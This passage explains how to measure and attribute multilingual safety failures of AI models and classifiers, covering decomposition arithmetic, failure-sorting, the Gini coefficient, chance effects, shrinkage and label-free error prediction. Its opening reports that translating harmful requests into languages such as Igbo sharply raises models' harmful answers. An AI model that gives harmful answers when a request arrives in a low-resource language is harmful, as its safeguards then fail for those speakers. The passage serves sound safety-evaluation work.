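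Translating only the request raised the average share of pages fetched from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in six other languages. In four commercial models, the share for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the share for harmless requests stayed near 95%, so the models weren't simply more willing to use the tool. Translating only the page had no consistent effect on harm.

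The same arithmetic can divide a rise in harmful answers between the decision to fetch a page and the decision about how to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fetched the page for 49.2% of the English requests and gave harmful answers to 21.4% of those, or about 11% of all requests. In Igbo the figures were 79.3% and 76.5%, or about 61%. The split depends on which rate is changed first, so we average the two orders, which attributes about 15 points of the 50-point rise to fetching and 35 to answering. Because one model makes both decisions, the split shows where the behaviour changed but not which component to replace.

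A conditional rate can be badly misleading when it covers different requests in each language, as the results for Haitian Creole show. Among requests for which the four commercial models fetched the page, harmful answers averaged 46.5% in English and 44.9% in Haitian Creole. But the models fetched pages for many more requests in Haitian Creole, and these extra requests hid an increase in harm. When Nawal and colleagues compared only requests for which a model had fetched the page in both languages, the rate of harmful answers was at least 19 points higher in Haitian Creole.

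In tests of tool use, an early mistake can make later steps fail. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) scores tool use in steps, such as whether the model called a tool when it should have, chose the right one and wrote the inputs in the user's language. It counts a step only if the earlier ones succeeded. This avoids blaming a later step for an earlier mistake, but if a model rarely reaches the last step, its score there may be based on only the easiest requests.

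### Sorting failures by cause

When a swap is impractical, researchers can inspect each failure and assign it a cause. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks on a simulated phone, such as answering email or arranging meetings, in English and ten other languages. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages.

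A language-model agent compared each failed attempt at a task in another language with its own successful attempt in English and chose the most likely cause of the failure. It attributed 55% of the gap between English and the other languages to the model, 35% to bad translation of the task and 10% to the automated checker. Five people reviewed 140 of these decisions in seven languages and agreed with 91.4% of them.

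The result depends heavily on which failures the researchers include:

| Tasks in the other language | Model | Translation | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Solved on some attempts | 75% | 12% | 13% |

A mistranslated task fails on every attempt, while a model's error may spoil only one. A developer who investigated only the tasks that always failed would therefore attribute most failures to translation. Caciolai and colleagues avoided this bias by sampling both tasks that always failed and tasks that sometimes failed, then weighting each group by its number of failed attempts.

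Unlike swapping, sorting has the drawback of giving each failure a single cause. In the two-part illustration, an unsafe answer occurs only when the model complies and the classifier misses, so choosing one as the cause would be arbitrary. The ten languages also don't include any like Amharic or Yoruba, for which the model's share might be quite different.

### Three measures of concentration

After assigning each failure to a part, a developer can check whether the failures cluster in particular languages, subjects or groups of users. The Forum wants results by language, dialect, type of harm and method of attack rather than one overall score. Each combination of part, subject and language is a cell in a table, such as the safety classifier on medical questions in Hausa.

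Suppose ten cells have 100 requests each, with 40, 25, 10, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 failures. The overall failure rate is 10%. The worst-group rate, the highest rate in any cell, is 40%. The two worst cells hold 65 of the 100 failures, so their share is 65%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, summarises all ten cells. Sort the n cells from fewest failures to most, and let xᵢ be the number in cell i:

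G = 2 Σ i·xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1) / n

Here Σ i·xᵢ is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 and so on up to 10×40, or 825, so G is 1,650 / 1,000 − 1.1, or 0.55. G would be 0 if every cell had the same number of failures and 0.9, the maximum for ten cells, if one cell had them all.

Fixing failures can raise the Gini coefficient without harming anyone. If the developer fixed every failure in the eight better cells and none in the two worst, failures would fall from 100 to 65, but the coefficient would rise from 0.55 to 0.82. The coefficient also doesn't identify the worst cells, so it can't replace the table.

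When cells differ in size, the share of failures and the worst-group rate can also lead to different priorities. If 2% of 9,000 English requests and 30% of 100 Swahili requests fail, English accounts for 180 of the 210 failures, or 86%. English therefore matters more for the total number of people affected, but Swahili has the worst-group rate, with its speakers 15 times as likely to meet a failure.

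### How chance imitates concentration

Splitting results into more cells leaves fewer prompts in each, and small cells vary a great deal by chance. Take ten cells of 20 prompts with a true failure rate of 10% everywhere. A given cell has a 4.3% chance of showing five or more failures, a measured rate of at least 25%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in more than a third of such tests, at least one language would look weak when it isn't. With eight languages and five subjects there are 40 cells, and the chance of at least one false finding rises to 83%.

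The Gini coefficient is misleading in the same way. With ten cells of 20 prompts each and no real differences between them, it averages about 0.33. With 100 requests per cell, it averages about 0.15, so the 0.55 in the earlier example is far above the chance level. Anyone who reports the coefficient should also report its value under chance.

Repeated sampling helps when a model answers the same prompt differently each time. Claude Opus 4.7's gap between English and other languages was 14.0 points on a single attempt, 9.1 when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed. The model could often solve the task in another language, but less reliably. Repetition doesn't make up for having few prompts. If three of the 20 Hausa prompts happen to be unusually hard, the results will still be biased after ten runs.

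Shrinkage moves each cell's rate towards the overall average, and moves it further when chance can explain more of the spread between cells. With 20 prompts per cell and a 10% failure rate, chance alone gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 20, or 0.0045. If the measured rates have a variance of 0.01, about 55% of it reflects real differences. A cell that measured 25% is 15 points above average, so its adjusted rate is 10 + 0.55 × 15, or about 18%. The item response model that Zhang and colleagues fitted shrinks the gaps for individual prompts in a similar way.

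But shrinkage also makes a truly dangerous cell look safer, and the effect is largest in cells with few prompts, which are often those for low-resource languages. A developer who sees a high raw rate in a small Amharic cell should collect more prompts, even if the adjusted rate looks tolerable.

Held-out confirmation is the most convincing check. The developer uses one set of prompts to find the worst cell and a fresh set to measure its failure rate. If the true rate is 10%, a cell that reached 25% by luck has only a 4% chance of reaching it again with 20 new prompts.

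### Predicting errors without labels

All these measures depend on someone deciding which answers are failures, but native speakers with the right expertise are scarce. Several methods are meant to predict errors from unlabelled data instead. A simple one compares a model's average confidence on new data with its confidence on familiar data. Another measures how often different models agree.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as noise, but on each of the three datasets that tested a model's worst subgroup, at most one method was effective.

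In one of those three, models had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they tended to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. One method ranked the models almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.92. The methods generally worked when the researchers used ordinary image categories as the subgroups, so misleading associations seem to cause more trouble for the methods than the division into groups does. All but two of the datasets contain images, and only three methods worked on each of the two text datasets. Still, a safety classifier that associates alarming words with harm could be confidently wrong in a similar way.

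Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to predict the errors of safety classifiers when privacy rules stop people from reading users' messages. GPT-5.4 received a message, the classifier's verdict and ten labelled examples from other datasets, and judged whether the verdict was right. These are averages over 13 datasets, with the best of three prompting methods for each classifier:

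| Safety classifier | Classifier's verdict is right | GPT-5.4 correctly judges the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 adds useful information, because always trusting the classifier would only score the figure in the middle column. But deciding whether a yes-or-no verdict is right also determines the correct label, so GPT-5.4 is in effect a second, larger classifier. It would help little in a language that it also reads badly. The main results have no breakdown by language, so they don't show how often that happens.

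Faulkner and colleagues also trained smaller models to estimate the probability that each verdict was right. Even the best model's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 points on average, so they can't be used to estimate a classifier's failure rate in Hausa. They were more useful for ranking verdicts, because an operator could accept the top 24% to 36%, depending on the classifier, with an error rate of at most 10%.

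Where privacy rules allow it, an operator could have native speakers review the lowest-ranked verdicts first. This would find errors quickly, but errors would be far more common in that sample than in ordinary traffic, so the operator would still need a random sample to measure the failure rate.
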